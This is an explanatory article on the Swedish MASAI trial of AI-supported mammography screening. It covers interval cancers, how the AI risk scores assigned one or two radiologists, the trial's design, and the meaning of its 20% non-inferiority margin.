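# The Swedish MASAI trial of AI-supported mammography screening

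## Breast screening, interval cancers and the January 2026 result

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is a Swedish randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening. Kristina Lång, a radiologist at Lund University, led the team, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray), as is standard in Sweden. In the AI group, an AI system marked suspicious areas on the images and rated each examination, and the rating determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect but that were found before the next screening, or within two years of the last scheduled one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening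 with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93, or 12% fewer in the AI group. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), meaning that if the two methods were equally good, about four in ten such trials would show a gap at least this large. The trial met its formal aim of non-inferiority, which was to show that AI-supported reading does not lead to over 20% more interval cancers than standard reading. Radiologists also found more cancers at screening in the AI group, and did 44% fewer readings.

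### A screening round in Sweden

Sweden introduced mammography screening in the 1980s and 1990s and invites all women aged 40 to 74. The official recommendation is one examination every 18 to 24 months. Socialstyrelsen's *Översyn av rekommendation om screening för bröstcancer* (2023) dates this recommendation to 2014. In practice, women under 55 attend every 18 months and older women every two years. Women with a moderate hereditary risk or a history of breast cancer attend every year.

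According to *Breast screening*, a page on the Swedish public health information service 1177, a letter gives the time and place of the appointment, the examination is free, and the visit takes about half an hour. Two plates press each breast flat while a member of staff takes two or three images. The result comes by letter a few weeks later.

Sweden's screening programme invites almost one million women each year, and 78% of them attend, according to the National Board of Health and Welfare's *National performance assessment of breast cancer screening with mammography* (2022). Screening detects about 60% of all breast cancers in Sweden. Sweden also starts screening early by European standards. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* advise against screening women of average risk at 40 to 44, and strongly recommend it only from 50 to 69. The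 median age in MASAI was about 54, so a good part of the evidence comes from women too young to be invited by many other programmes.

### Two readers, recall and consensus

A radiologist who reads a screening mammogram either finds nothing suspicious or recalls the woman, which means the clinic calls her back for further tests, usually more imaging and sometimes a biopsy. Most recalls are false positives, meaning the woman does not have cancer. The trial's control group gives an idea of the proportions in ordinary Swedish practice. In MASAI's first safety report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023), Lång, Josefsson and colleagues counted 817 recalls among 40,024 women in that group, about 2%. Of the women recalled, 203 had cancer, roughly one in four.

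Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a screening test performs. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening catches, calculated as screen-detected cancers divided by the sum of screen-detected and interval cancers. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists do not recall. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, of whom 100 have cancer. Radiologists find 75 of these cancers at screening and the other 25 surface later as interval cancers, so sensitivity is 75%. The clinic recalls 198 of the 9,900 women without cancer, so specificity is 98%. Even with 98% specificity, false alarms outnumber detected cancers by more than two to one because so few of the women have cancer.

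Sensitivity can rise without any fall in the number of interval cancers. If a new method in the same example finds 25 additional cancers at screening and 25 interval cancers still follow, sensitivity rises to 80% (100 out of 125). Some of the additional cancers might have surfaced only years later, or never (overdiagnosis). In MASAI, sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, while specificity was 98.5% in both.

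European programmes use two readers because one reader misses too many cancers. For its guidelines, the European Commission (2019) pooled the studies that compared double with single reading. Two readers found 8% more cancers than one, and sensitivity was 83% with two readers and 75% with one. Interval cancers fell from 220 per 100,000 mammograms with one reader to 172 with two (ratio 0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.95). The Commission rated its certainty as moderate. The three studies behind the sensitivity figures used X-ray film, which digital images have since replaced in most European programmes.

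More recent data from digital mammography are consistent with this. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 women, the second radiologist raised the detection rate from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000. The second reading also added 612 recalls, 82 of which led to a cancer diagnosis.

Whether a second reader raises or lowers the number of recalls depends largely on what happens when the readers disagree. *Double reading in breast cancer screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and Stinton, 2018) looked back at more than 800,000 mammograms and found that a second reading led to more cancers detected and fewer women recalled. Many programmes send doubtful cases to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists review the images and decide together whether to recall the woman. Others use arbitration, where a third reader decides. According to research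 summarised in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, double reading produces more recalls than single reading when there is no such step, and fewer when there is.

Programmes also differ in whether the second radiologist can see the first one's opinion. In Skåne, the southern region where MASAI took place, the second reader can see it, so the two readings are less independent than the term "double reading" suggests.

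Screening takes a lot of specialist time, most of it spent on normal images. The National Board of Health and Welfare found that the vast majority of Swedish mammography units are short of breast radiologists, a problem that has drawn attention since the 1990s. This shortage is the practical reason for wanting to drop the second reader where that is safe.

### Where interval cancers come from

Some interval cancers were visible on the screening mammogram, but radiologists overlooked them or judged them harmless. Others were already in the breast but did not show, often because dense tissue hid them or the tumour grew in a pattern that barely changes the image. The rest were new, or grew so fast that they went from undetectable to noticeable between two screenings.

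Radiologists estimate the proportions by re-examining the earlier mammograms. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers in population mammography screening* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) reviewed such studies, most of which classified 20 to 25% of interval cancers as missed. Others show "minimal signs", so faint that a competent reader could reasonably have let them pass. The majority are invisible on the earlier image even to someone who knows that a cancer followed. In these cases, radiologists cannot tell from the earlier image whether the tumour was hidden or did not yet exist, so the split between those two causes is largely guesswork.

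The share of missed cancers is also uncertain, because hindsight inflates it. Houssami and Hunter describe an experiment in which six radiologists read the same 100 mammograms three times. Twenty of the mammograms came from women who later had an interval cancer. When the radiologists did not know that the set included interval cancers, they classified on average 24% of them as missed. The figure rose to 33% when they knew, and to 42% when they could also see the later diagnostic images.

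### Why the interval cancer rate matters

Interval cancers are on average more dangerous than cancers found at screening. In one large Dutch programme cited by Houssami and Hunter, 52% of interval cancers were stage T2 or higher (usually a tumour wider than 2 cm), compared with 21.5% of screen-detected cancers. Interval cancers had also spread to the lymph nodes more often (46.3% compared with 7.7%). *Radiological features of screening-detected and interval breast cancers and subsequent survival in Eastern Finnish women* reports that interval cancers are also more often triple negative, meaning they lack the receptors that hormone treatment and HER2 drugs target.

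Part of this gap reflects which tumours screening tends to catch. A slow-growing tumour is visible on a mammogram for years before the woman notices anything, while a fast-growing one may be visible for only months. Screening therefore finds more of the slow tumours, and more of the fast ones appear between screens. A Norwegian study in the same review found practically the same survival for women with interval cancers as for women whose cancers were diagnosed without any screening (hazard ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.15). Detecting a cancer at screening that would otherwise have been an interval cancer therefore does not automatically give the woman the better prognosis of the average screen-detected case. She benefits if the earlier diagnosis improves what treatment can do for her.

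Screening aims to prevent deaths from breast cancer, but these accumulate slowly, and few follow any one round of screening. Interval cancers appear within two years, and each is a cancer that screening did not catch early. Many programmes therefore routinely track the interval cancer rate to check quality. Researchers often have no better measure, and even for double reading, the European Commission found no estimate of the effect on mortality.

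Comparisons of interval cancer rates between programmes are unreliable, however. Houssami and Hunter found rates from 8.4 to 21.1 per 10,000 in most programmes that screen every two years. Part of the variation comes from differences in what the programmes count, how long they follow women and how common breast cancer is locally. The National Board of Health and Welfare also found more interval cancers where the time between screenings was longer. A randomised control group, with women from the same clinics in the same months, removes most of these problems.

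The 12% difference in MASAI amounts to about 2 fewer interval cancers per 10,000 women. In the Commission's pooled studies, using two readers instead of one was associated with about 5 fewer per 10,000 mammograms. In Britain, taking two images of each breast instead of one was associated with 6.8 fewer per 10,000. These older figures come from observational studies, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that the MASAI reduction would be modest by the standards of the field, even if it were certain.

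McDonald's *AI-assisted mammograms pick up more cancers and reduce later diagnoses*, written for the Australian Science Media Centre, uses "later diagnoses" to mean diagnoses between screenings. A reader could easily take the phrase to mean advanced cancer, which is different. About half of the interval cancers were at stage T2 or beyond (48 of 93 in the control group and 38 of 82 in the AI group), and some cancers found at screening are already large. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) attributes a 12% reduction in interval cancers to the AI procedure, a claim that the p-value of 0.41 does not support.

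### Why researchers expected AI to help

In their 2023 safety report, Lång and colleagues wrote that about 20 to 30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram, and gave this as a reason for the trial. If that is right, better reading alone could catch some of these cancers at screening, without a new scanner or an additional examination.

Computer-aided detection (CAD), in which software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, is much older than MASAI, and its record is poor. The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammography in 1998. Its use spread quickly after Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists read 74% of Medicare screening mammograms with it. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman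 and colleagues (2015) compared 495,818 American mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without. The cancer detection rate was 4.1 per 1,000 either way, and specificity hardly differed.

The main problem was the number of false marks. Lehman and colleagues calculated that even with a 20% gain in sensitivity, the most optimistic assumption in the literature, CAD would help find one additional cancer per 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it. Radiologists may also have come to rely on the software. Among the 107 who read both with and without CAD, sensitivity was lower with it, perhaps because readers pass over a visible cancer more easily when the software has left it unmarked. This finding comes from a subgroup in an observational study, and Lehman and colleagues advise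 caution. There is firmer evidence that the advantage CAD had shown in laboratory tests on selected images did not carry over to the clinic.

Newer systems use deep learning, in which software learns what cancers look like from large numbers of past mammograms. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021) tested an earlier version of the deep-learning system that MASAI later used on the screening mammograms of 429 women in southern Sweden who went on to have an interval cancer between 2013 and 2017. Two experienced radiologists reviewed the images together and judged that 61% of the cancers were not visible, 26% showed minimal signs and 13% had been missed.

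The AI then scored the same images from 1 to 10. It gave 143 of the 429 the highest score, which about one examination in ten receives in ordinary screening. In 47 of these, the radiologists could see no cancer even in hindsight, and in another 13 the AI did not mark the right place. The remaining 83 cancers, 19.3% of the total (95% confidence interval 15.9 to 23.4), were visible in retrospect and the AI had located them correctly. Among the 35 women who died or whose cancer had spread to distant organs, the corresponding number was 8.

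The 19% is a theoretical ceiling, because no clinic could recall every woman with the highest score, a tenth of all participants. With a stricter threshold that picks out 4% of examinations, the share fell to 11.2%, and at 1% it was 4.7%. The reviewers knew that every case was an interval cancer, which tends to raise the number judged visible. The set contained no healthy women, so the study could not measure false positives. It also could not show whether radiologists in daily practice would act on a correct mark, which is where CAD had failed. At least one author is affiliated with ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the system.

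The 2021 study also did not examine what happens when a programme removes a reader. MASAI added the AI and, for most examinations, removed the second radiologist. Based on the Commission's figures for double reading, removing that radiologist should by itself lead to more interval cancers, so the AI had to offset that increase before it could bring any improvement.

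## How mammograms are read with the AI, step by step

In MASAI, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the procedure with the images of a woman whose examination scored 10. The AI had circled a small mass with spiky edges. The clinic recalled her, and further tests showed an invasive cancer 5 mm across that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Most examinations go through fewer steps because their scores are lower.

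### From images to a risk score

A standard examination in the trial consisted of two X-ray images of each breast, one from above and one at an angle. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara 1.7.0, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, searched these images for calcifications and soft-tissue lesions. Calcifications are small specks of calcium, a typical sign of in situ cancer (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts or lobules). Soft-tissue lesions include masses, distortions of the normal tissue pattern and asymmetries.

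The AI gives each suspicious region a score, which in MASAI ran from 1 to 98. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* describes the preceding version of the software, in which separate modules detect the two kinds of abnormality. Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022) report in *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* that the whole examination takes its score from the highest-scoring image. A single suspicious spot can therefore put an otherwise normal examination in the top group.

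ScreenPoint trained and tested the software on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. In their 2023 safety report, Lång and colleagues write that the database contains more than 10,000 cancers, annotated using biopsy results. Some annotations mark tumours that were visible on earlier mammograms but that radiologists had missed. These examples matter for a trial about interval cancers because software trained only on cancers that radiologists had found would have few examples of the ones they overlook. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* gives a larger figure for the same version, over a million mammograms. The two sources may be counting different things, as one examination usually contains four images.

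The software uses only the woman's current images. It has no information about her age or risk factors, and this version cannot compare the images with her earlier ones, as a radiologist can.

For US approval, ScreenPoint tested the software without radiologists on 819 mammography examinations with cancer and 4,797 without cancer. According to the company's summary, reproduced by Innolitics, the software detected 94.7% of calcifications at a setting that produced 0.11 false marks per image, and 92.6% of soft-tissue lesions at a setting that produced 0.17 per image. Combined, these rates give about one false mark per four-image examination, compared with roughly two to four per woman for the older CAD systems described in the previous section.

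The risk score ranks examinations by how suspicious they are. It is not a probability of cancer, so a score of 5 does not mean a 50% risk. ScreenPoint calibrated the score so that each of the ten levels would hold about a tenth of mammograms from women without cancer. A score of 10 therefore means that an examination is among the most suspicious tenth.

In MASAI, examinations were spread less evenly across the scores than intended. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, 21.0% had a score of 1 and only 7.2% had a score of 10. The mammography equipment may be part of the reason. MASAI used GE machines, as did the Norwegian hospital in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (Koch, Larsen and colleagues, 2023), where 23.9% of examinations without cancer had a score of 1. In the data Larsen and colleagues used, which came from Siemens machines, 10.1% of examinations had a score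 of 10, close to the target. The women in these studies also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), describes a plan for about 10% of examinations to get two readers, but the actual share was more than a quarter smaller.

### One radiologist or two

Examinations scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two, through separate worklists. Only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read from the single-reading list. The software failed to produce a score for 306 of the first 39,996 women, so their examinations got ordinary double reading.

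Retrospective studies of the same software version supported this split. In those studies, 87 to 90% of screen-detected cancers and 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10. If most of the cancers that radiologists can find are in a small group, a second reader is most useful there. Larsen and colleagues compared 11 other ways to use the scores, using 122,969 past examinations from Norway.

The AI can replace one of the two readers. A radiologist still reads every examination, and the software selects suspicious ones for further review. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* examines a Danish version in which the AI replaces the first reader. The drawback is that the most suspicious images get one human reader instead of two. In Norway, 23% of screen-detected cancers had been picked out by only one of the two radiologists. Partly for that reason, Larsen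 and colleagues prefer two radiologists for examinations with high scores, as in MASAI.

A programme can also let the AI clear low-scoring examinations alone, which saves the most work. Readings fall by 50% if no radiologist looks at scores 1 to 5 and two radiologists read the rest, and by 90% if the AI clears everything up to 9. But if the software gives a cancer a low score, no radiologist can correct it. Lång and colleagues also point to unresolved ethical and legal questions about software that reads alone. The FDA cleared Transpara 1.7.0 in June 2021 only as an aid for physicians, who are not to base patient decisions on its output alone.

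The most cautious option is to keep both radiologists and add the AI as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes this setup in ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier Swedish study. The radiologists did not see the AI's results, and any examination the AI scored above a set threshold went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This can catch cancers that both radiologists miss, but it doesn't ease the shortage of radiologists, because both still read every mammogram.

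### What the radiologist sees

Radiologists in the AI group saw the risk score from the start, first in the worklist and again on the image monitor. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also supplied detection marks, which highlight suspicious areas. The radiologist first read the images with these marks hidden, then switched them on before finishing the case.

Lång and colleagues restricted the marks to examinations with higher scores because unnecessary marks could disturb the reading or lead to more false positives. Within those examinations, only regions scoring above 42 got a mark. The team expected marks to be available for about 30% of examinations, but the actual share was 23% because of the uneven scale.

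In other studies, radiologists see the AI's output only at the consensus meeting, to limit automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The MASAI team showed it earlier because they wanted the score to influence the radiologists. They reasoned that radiologists who know cancer is very rare among women with low scores will be slower to recall one over a doubtful shadow, which should reduce false positives. Knowing that cancer is common among women with high scores should make radiologists look harder and recall more readily, so that they miss fewer cancers.

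There is some evidence that the share of cancers in a set of images affects how radiologists read it. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* used 758 past examinations, half of them from women with cancer. When radiologists had originally read these images in everyday screening, where cancer is rare, sensitivity was 61% and specificity 98%. In the cancer-rich study set, without AI, sensitivity was 81% and specificity 67%. Radiologists may also recall more freely in a study, where no woman is actually called back, so the share of cancers may not fully explain the difference. When they read the study set with AI support, sensitivity fell to 75% and specificity rose to 86%. The AI helped them find 16 cancers they had missed without it, but they missed 39 that they had found without it.

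MASAI has not yet shown whether the scores changed radiologists' decisions in the way the team hoped. The control group's images had no AI scores, so the published results cannot be used to compare similar examinations read with and without a visible score. Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that the team is now running the same software on the control group's images to make this comparison. Until then, the trial's results show the combined effect of triage, visible scores and marks, but not how much each contributes.

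### The recall decision

The software flagged about the top 1% of examinations as "extra high risk", using a cut-off of 9.8 on the underlying continuous scale. Radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. For all other examinations, they decided as usual whether to clear the woman, recall her, send a difficult case to a consensus meeting, or ask for new images if the quality was poor. They could also recall a woman because she had reported a symptom such as a lump. These made up 26% of recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9, and under 3% among those with a score of 10.

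Radiologists overruled the flag more often than they followed it, even though the instruction sounds close to automatic recall. Among the first 39,996 women, the software flagged 490. Radiologists recalled 189 of them (39%), of whom 136 had cancer. In the full trial, the software flagged 655 women, and radiologists recalled the same proportion.

Some proposals would have the software automatically recall women whose scores are above a threshold. In MASAI, automatically recalling every flagged woman would have added 301 recalls to the 861 that took place, an increase of 35%. Most of these extra recalls would probably have been false alarms, though a few of the women may have had a cancer that the radiologists wrongly dismissed. Hernström and colleagues cite the low recall rate among flagged examinations as a reason to leave the final decision with radiologists.

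### Where the cancers were

Lång and colleagues published the numbers of women, recalls and cancers at each score. The table groups these counts by how the radiologists handled the examinations and includes rates calculated from them.

| Risk score | Readers | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One, no marks | 30,464 | 259 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One, with marks | 6,351 | 181 | 30 | 4.7 |
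| 10, not flagged | Two, with marks | 2,385 | 227 | 72 | 30.2 |
| 10, flagged | Two, with marks | 490 | 189 | 136 | 277.6 |
| No score | Two, no AI | 306 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 39,996 | 861 | 244 | 6.1 |

Radiologists found one cancer for every 5,077 women with scores of 1 to 7, one for every 212 with scores of 8 or 9, and one for every 14 with a score of 10. The 7% of women with a score of 10 had 85% of the screen-detected cancers, and the 1.2% whom the software flagged had more than half. Half of the women recalled with a score of 10 had cancer, compared with about one in 43 of those recalled with scores of 1 to 7.

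In the European Commission's pooled studies, two readers found 8% more cancers than one. If this gain were the same at every score, then by a rough calculation a second radiologist would have to read about 63,000 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 to find one additional cancer. The figure would be about 2,600 at scores of 8 and 9, and about 190 at a score of 10.

The real gain probably varies between groups, but the Norwegian data suggest that the second reader adds little at low scores. When Larsen and colleagues removed the second radiologist only for scores of 1 to 7, 746 of the 752 screen-detected cancers were still found.

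The evidence for using one reader at scores of 8 and 9 is weaker. None of the 11 Norwegian scenarios tested MASAI's exact rule, which assigned one reader to scores up to 9 and two to a score of 10. The cancer rate at scores of 8 and 9 was 4.7 per 1,000, almost the same as the 5.1 per 1,000 that radiologists found in the control group, where every examination had two readers. If double reading is worth the effort in ordinary screening, it is arguably worth it for these women too. The MASAI procedure gave their single radiologist the detection marks instead. Adding a second radiologist at these scores would have required 6,351 more readings, increasing the AI group's total by about 14%.

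### Why a low score cannot rule out cancer

The six cancers at scores of 1 to 7 included one at each score except 5. A fifth of the women received the lowest score, 1, including one with cancer. Healthcare in Europe's *Breast cancer screening* shows a similar case from Norway, in which radiologists found invasive cancer at screening in a 60-year-old woman whose images the AI had scored 1.

The table also leaves out cancers that did not lead to a recall. A cancer that the software scored low and the radiologist did not see could appear only later, as an interval cancer. Koch and colleagues used the same version of Transpara to score earlier screening images from 305 Norwegian women who later had interval cancers. Of these, 183 (60%) scored below 10, 109 (36%) scored between 1 and 7, and 23 had the lowest score. Among the 949 screen-detected cancers in the same study, only 26 (3%) scored between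 1 and 7.

Another company's software gave a similar result in a much larger set, just over a million Norwegian examinations. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, looked at the 70% of examinations that the software rated least suspicious. These accounted for 1.8% of the screen-detected cancers but 34.5% of the interval cancers. Counting both types, about 1 in 1,000 of these examinations were followed by a cancer diagnosis, compared with nearly 8 in 1,000 across the whole set. Cancer is therefore much less likely when the score is low, but some women with low scores will still have it.

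Most interval cancers are invisible on the earlier mammogram, so many of these low scores are not software errors, and a second radiologist would not have found those cancers either. Other tumours are present but hard to see, such as invasive lobular cancer, which often changes the image only subtly. In Koch and colleagues' data, 29% of invasive lobular interval cancers scored 10, compared with 42% of interval cancers of the most common invasive type, although only 48 women had lobular interval cancers.

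In other cases, a radiologist can detect a cancer that the software scores as low suspicion. Hovda and colleagues found 107 screen-detected cancers among the 70% of examinations that the software scored as least suspicious. In 12 of them, both radiologists had independently rated the images 3 or higher on a five-point scale of suspicion, so these were not borderline findings.

In MASAI, a radiologist still read every low-scoring examination. The 30,464 readings at scores of 1 to 7 led to 6 cancer diagnoses and 253 false positives, 41% of all false positives in the AI group at that point. Using the software alone for these examinations would have avoided many of the false positives, though not the recalls of women who had reported a lump or another symptom. It would also have missed any of the six cancers that only the radiologist had noticed.

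## How the trial was designed

The MASAI team tested this procedure inside the regular screening programme. Screening in the two groups differed only in how the mammograms were read, so a difference in later cancers should come from the reading or from chance.

### Who took part

Women joined the trial at four screening sites in Malmö, Lund, Landskrona and Trelleborg. All the images went to the Unilabs mammography unit at Skåne University Hospital in Malmö, where one team of radiologists read them and examined the women they recalled. The same radiologists, with the same recall habits, therefore read the images for both groups, but one team's results may not apply to other clinics.

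The trial had no exclusion criteria, so any woman eligible for screening could take part. This included women whom researchers might otherwise leave out to get tidier data, such as those with breast implants. The trial also included 2,173 women with a history of breast cancer and 113 with a moderate hereditary risk, which Lång and colleagues define as a lifetime risk of 18 to 29%. Together, the two groups made up about 2% of participants.

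The Swedish Ethical Review Authority waived the requirement for written consent. Women received information about the trial in invitation letters and text-message reminders, which linked to a website with details. They could opt out at their appointment and get standard double reading. By the interim analysis, 127 of 80,160 women had opted out, and by the end of recruitment, 172 of 106,106 had done so, or about one in 600.

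Trials that require signed consent often attract people who are healthier than average. MASAI largely avoided this problem, and its participants closely resemble the women who attend screening in the region. They do not represent the women who skip screening, who make up about 22% of those invited nationally. It is unclear how many participants knew they were in a trial. The website was in Swedish and English, and Hernström and colleagues write that up to 35% of the target population has an immigrant background. The clinics do not routinely record ethnicity, so the team cannot check whether the procedure worked equally well for different ethnic groups.

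### Random assignment after the mammogram

The hospital's digital image archive used a random number generator to assign each examination to one of the two groups with equal probability, but only after the radiographer had taken the images. A radiographer who knew the group in advance might have positioned the breast more carefully, or retaken a doubtful image more readily, for one group than for the other.

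The women did not know which group they were in either. This matters for interval cancers, because many are found when a woman notices a symptom and sees a doctor. A woman who knew that AI had helped to clear her mammogram might feel reassured and wait longer, and a diagnosis delayed past the follow-up period would not count.

The two groups were very similar. The average age was 55.1 in both, and 1,071 women in the AI group and 1,102 in the control group had a history of breast cancer. With more than 50,000 women per group, unrecorded risk factors should also be close to balanced.

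A few women did not get the reading they were originally assigned. If a woman had to come back for new images because the first ones were poor, the archive randomised her again. As a result, 26 women in the AI group got standard reading and 30 in the control group got AI-supported reading. Another 342 women in the AI group got standard reading because the software failed to analyse their images. The team counted all these women in their original groups. It excluded 19 others from the analysis, mostly because they did not return for new images or turned out to have lymphoma, a different cancer.

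### Sixteen radiologists who read for both groups

The radiologists knew which group they were reading for. This was almost unavoidable because the risk scores and detection marks were part of the method being tested.

Sixteen radiologists took part, and 14 had more than five years of experience. Most read over 5,000 examinations a year. Before each reading session, the radiologist rolled a die and read for the control group on a roll of 1 to 3 or the AI group on a roll of 4 to 6. Without the die, the most skilled radiologists, or those keenest on AI, might have chosen one group's worklist more often. Because the radiologists rolled for themselves, the method relied on them to follow the result.

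Only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read examinations alone, which made the comparison slightly uneven. One of the 16 radiologists did not meet this requirement and could read any examination in the control group, but in the AI group only those that also had a second reader. Lång and colleagues doubt that a single radiologist had much influence on the results.

Using the same radiologists for both groups prevents differences in skill from being mistaken for an effect of the AI, but it lets experience with one group affect how they read images in the other. A radiologist who has spent months looking at the AI's marks may start to notice similar signs in unmarked images. That would improve reading in the control group and make the two methods look more alike than they are. Separate teams would have avoided this, but with only eight radiologists in each, one team could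 easily have been better than the other.

Knowing which group a woman is in can also affect how carefully a radiologist reads her images. A radiologist reading alone may take more care because no colleague will check the images. That effect is part of the procedure and would probably also occur in ordinary use. But if radiologists tried harder because they wanted the trial to succeed, that would be a bias, since the extra effort might fade once the trial was over. Two of the readers, Kristina Lång and Ingvar Andersson, were also investigators in the trial. Lång knew the interim results during recruitment, but the other readers did not.

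Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have become better at working with the AI over time. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found 20% more cancers at screening in the AI group than in the control group, and 29% more in the whole trial. Subtracting the interim counts from the final ones leaves 94 cancers among about 13,000 women in the AI group and 59 among about 12,800 in the control group, a rate 57% higher in the AI group. This calculation is rough because some cancers from the earlier period may have entered the records late. The numbers are also so small that chance could explain the rise.

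These biases affect recalls and screen-detected cancers most directly, since both depend on the judgement of a radiologist who knows which group the woman is in. The interval cancer count is less vulnerable because it depends on diagnoses made later, outside screening, and a radiologist can lower it only by recalling women who have cancer. Recalling more women on weak suspicion would find some of these cancers, but it would also produce more false positives, and the false-positive rate in the interim analysis was 1.5% in both groups.

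### What non-inferiority means

Most trials test whether a new method is better than the old one. Researchers assume there is no difference and look for evidence against that assumption. To compare interval cancer rates, they divide the rate in the AI group by the rate in the control group. If the whole 95% confidence interval for this ratio lies below 1, they conclude that the AI group did better.

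If the interval includes 1, the trial has not found a difference, but it has not shown that the methods are equally good either. A small trial can easily miss a large difference, so "no significant difference" is weak reassurance for a screening programme that wants to remove a reader.

In a non-inferiority trial, researchers start by assuming that the new method is worse by more than a fixed margin, then look for evidence against that assumption (Oczkowski, 2014, *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials*). In MASAI the margin was 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval had to be below 1.20. The invented results below show how this works.

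| Ratio of interval cancer rates (95% confidence interval) | Non-inferior with a 20% margin? | What an ordinary comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (0.66 to 0.97) | Yes | AI group better |
| 0.95 (0.78 to 1.15) | Yes | No clear difference |
| 1.00 (0.80 to 1.25) | No | No clear difference |
| 1.10 (1.03 to 1.18) | Yes | AI group worse |

The third result fails even though the two rates are identical, because the trial is too imprecise to rule out a 25% increase. MASAI's actual result resembles the second, with an upper limit of 1.18.

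Results like the one in the last row do occur, though they look odd. Cuzick and Sasieni (2022), in *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials*, describe TARGIT-A, a trial that compared radiotherapy given during breast cancer surgery with conventional radiotherapy. Within five years, the cancer had come back in the same breast area in 24 women given radiotherapy during surgery and 11 given conventional radiotherapy, a statistically significant difference. The new treatment still counted as non-inferior because the upper limit of the difference was 2.09 percentage points, below the researchers' margin of 2.5.

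### Why MASAI asked this question

The AI procedure was almost certain to save work, since it removed the second reader from about nine examinations in ten, but it was unclear whether it would miss more cancers. For a programme short of radiologists, a method that needs far fewer readings and misses no more cancers is already an improvement, even though it would fail a trial that required a reduction in interval cancers.

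Superiority was a secondary hypothesis. The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)*, states that AI-supported screening would count as superior if the interval cancer rate was "statistically and clinically significantly lower". It does not specify how large a reduction would be clinically significant. Superiority is tested with the same confidence interval as non-inferiority, but the upper limit must be below 1.00 instead of 1.20, which usually requires many more women.

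The registration appeared on 9 April 2021, three days before the first women entered the trial. It listed the interval cancer rate as the measure of success and included the 20% limit, so the team could not later change either to suit the data.

### How strict is a 20% margin?

Lång and colleagues justify the margin by the "interplay" between reading workload and interval cancers. They considered a possible increase of up to 20% in interval cancers acceptable given the work saved. At the MASAI control group's rate of 1.76 per 1,000 women, that would mean about 3.5 more interval cancers per 10,000 women screened.

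In the European Commission's pooled studies, the interval cancer rate was about 28% higher with one reader than with two. A method that led to 20% more interval cancers than double reading would therefore lose roughly 70% of the second reader's benefit. According to Oczkowski, most researchers choose a margin that preserves 80 to 85% of the established treatment's effect. The pooled estimate is uncertain and comes from older observational studies, but it suggests that the trial's 20% margin was generous.

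The margin also looks wider when applied only to the interval cancers that better reading could prevent. In 2021, Lång and colleagues classified 61% of interval cancers as not visible on the earlier mammogram, and the reading method can hardly change the number of these. If that number stays constant, a 20% increase in all interval cancers requires an increase of about 50% among the visible ones.

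Experts disagree on whether expected savings should influence the non-inferiority margin. Cuzick and Sasieni write that the margin should take the new treatment's other benefits into account, and that patients, clinicians and researchers should ideally set it together. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft that applies to medicines, rejects widening the margin for advantages that are only expected. It recommends demonstrating the advantages in the trial and then weighing them against any loss. MASAI measured the workload, so a screening programme can weigh any savings against any loss itself, using the confidence interval instead of the conclusion "non-inferior".

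The trial had no group in which one radiologist read the mammograms without AI. Non-inferiority to double reading therefore does not prove that the AI procedure prevents more interval cancers than a single radiologist would without it. A third group could have tested this directly, but would have given some women less than the Swedish standard of care.

The form of double reading used for comparison also matters. In Skåne, the second reader can see the first reader's opinion, whereas in Norway the two radiologists work independently, according to *AIMS Norway*, the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's description of a randomised trial of AI there. If independent reading catches more cancers, a method that matches double reading in Skåne might still catch fewer than double reading in Norway.

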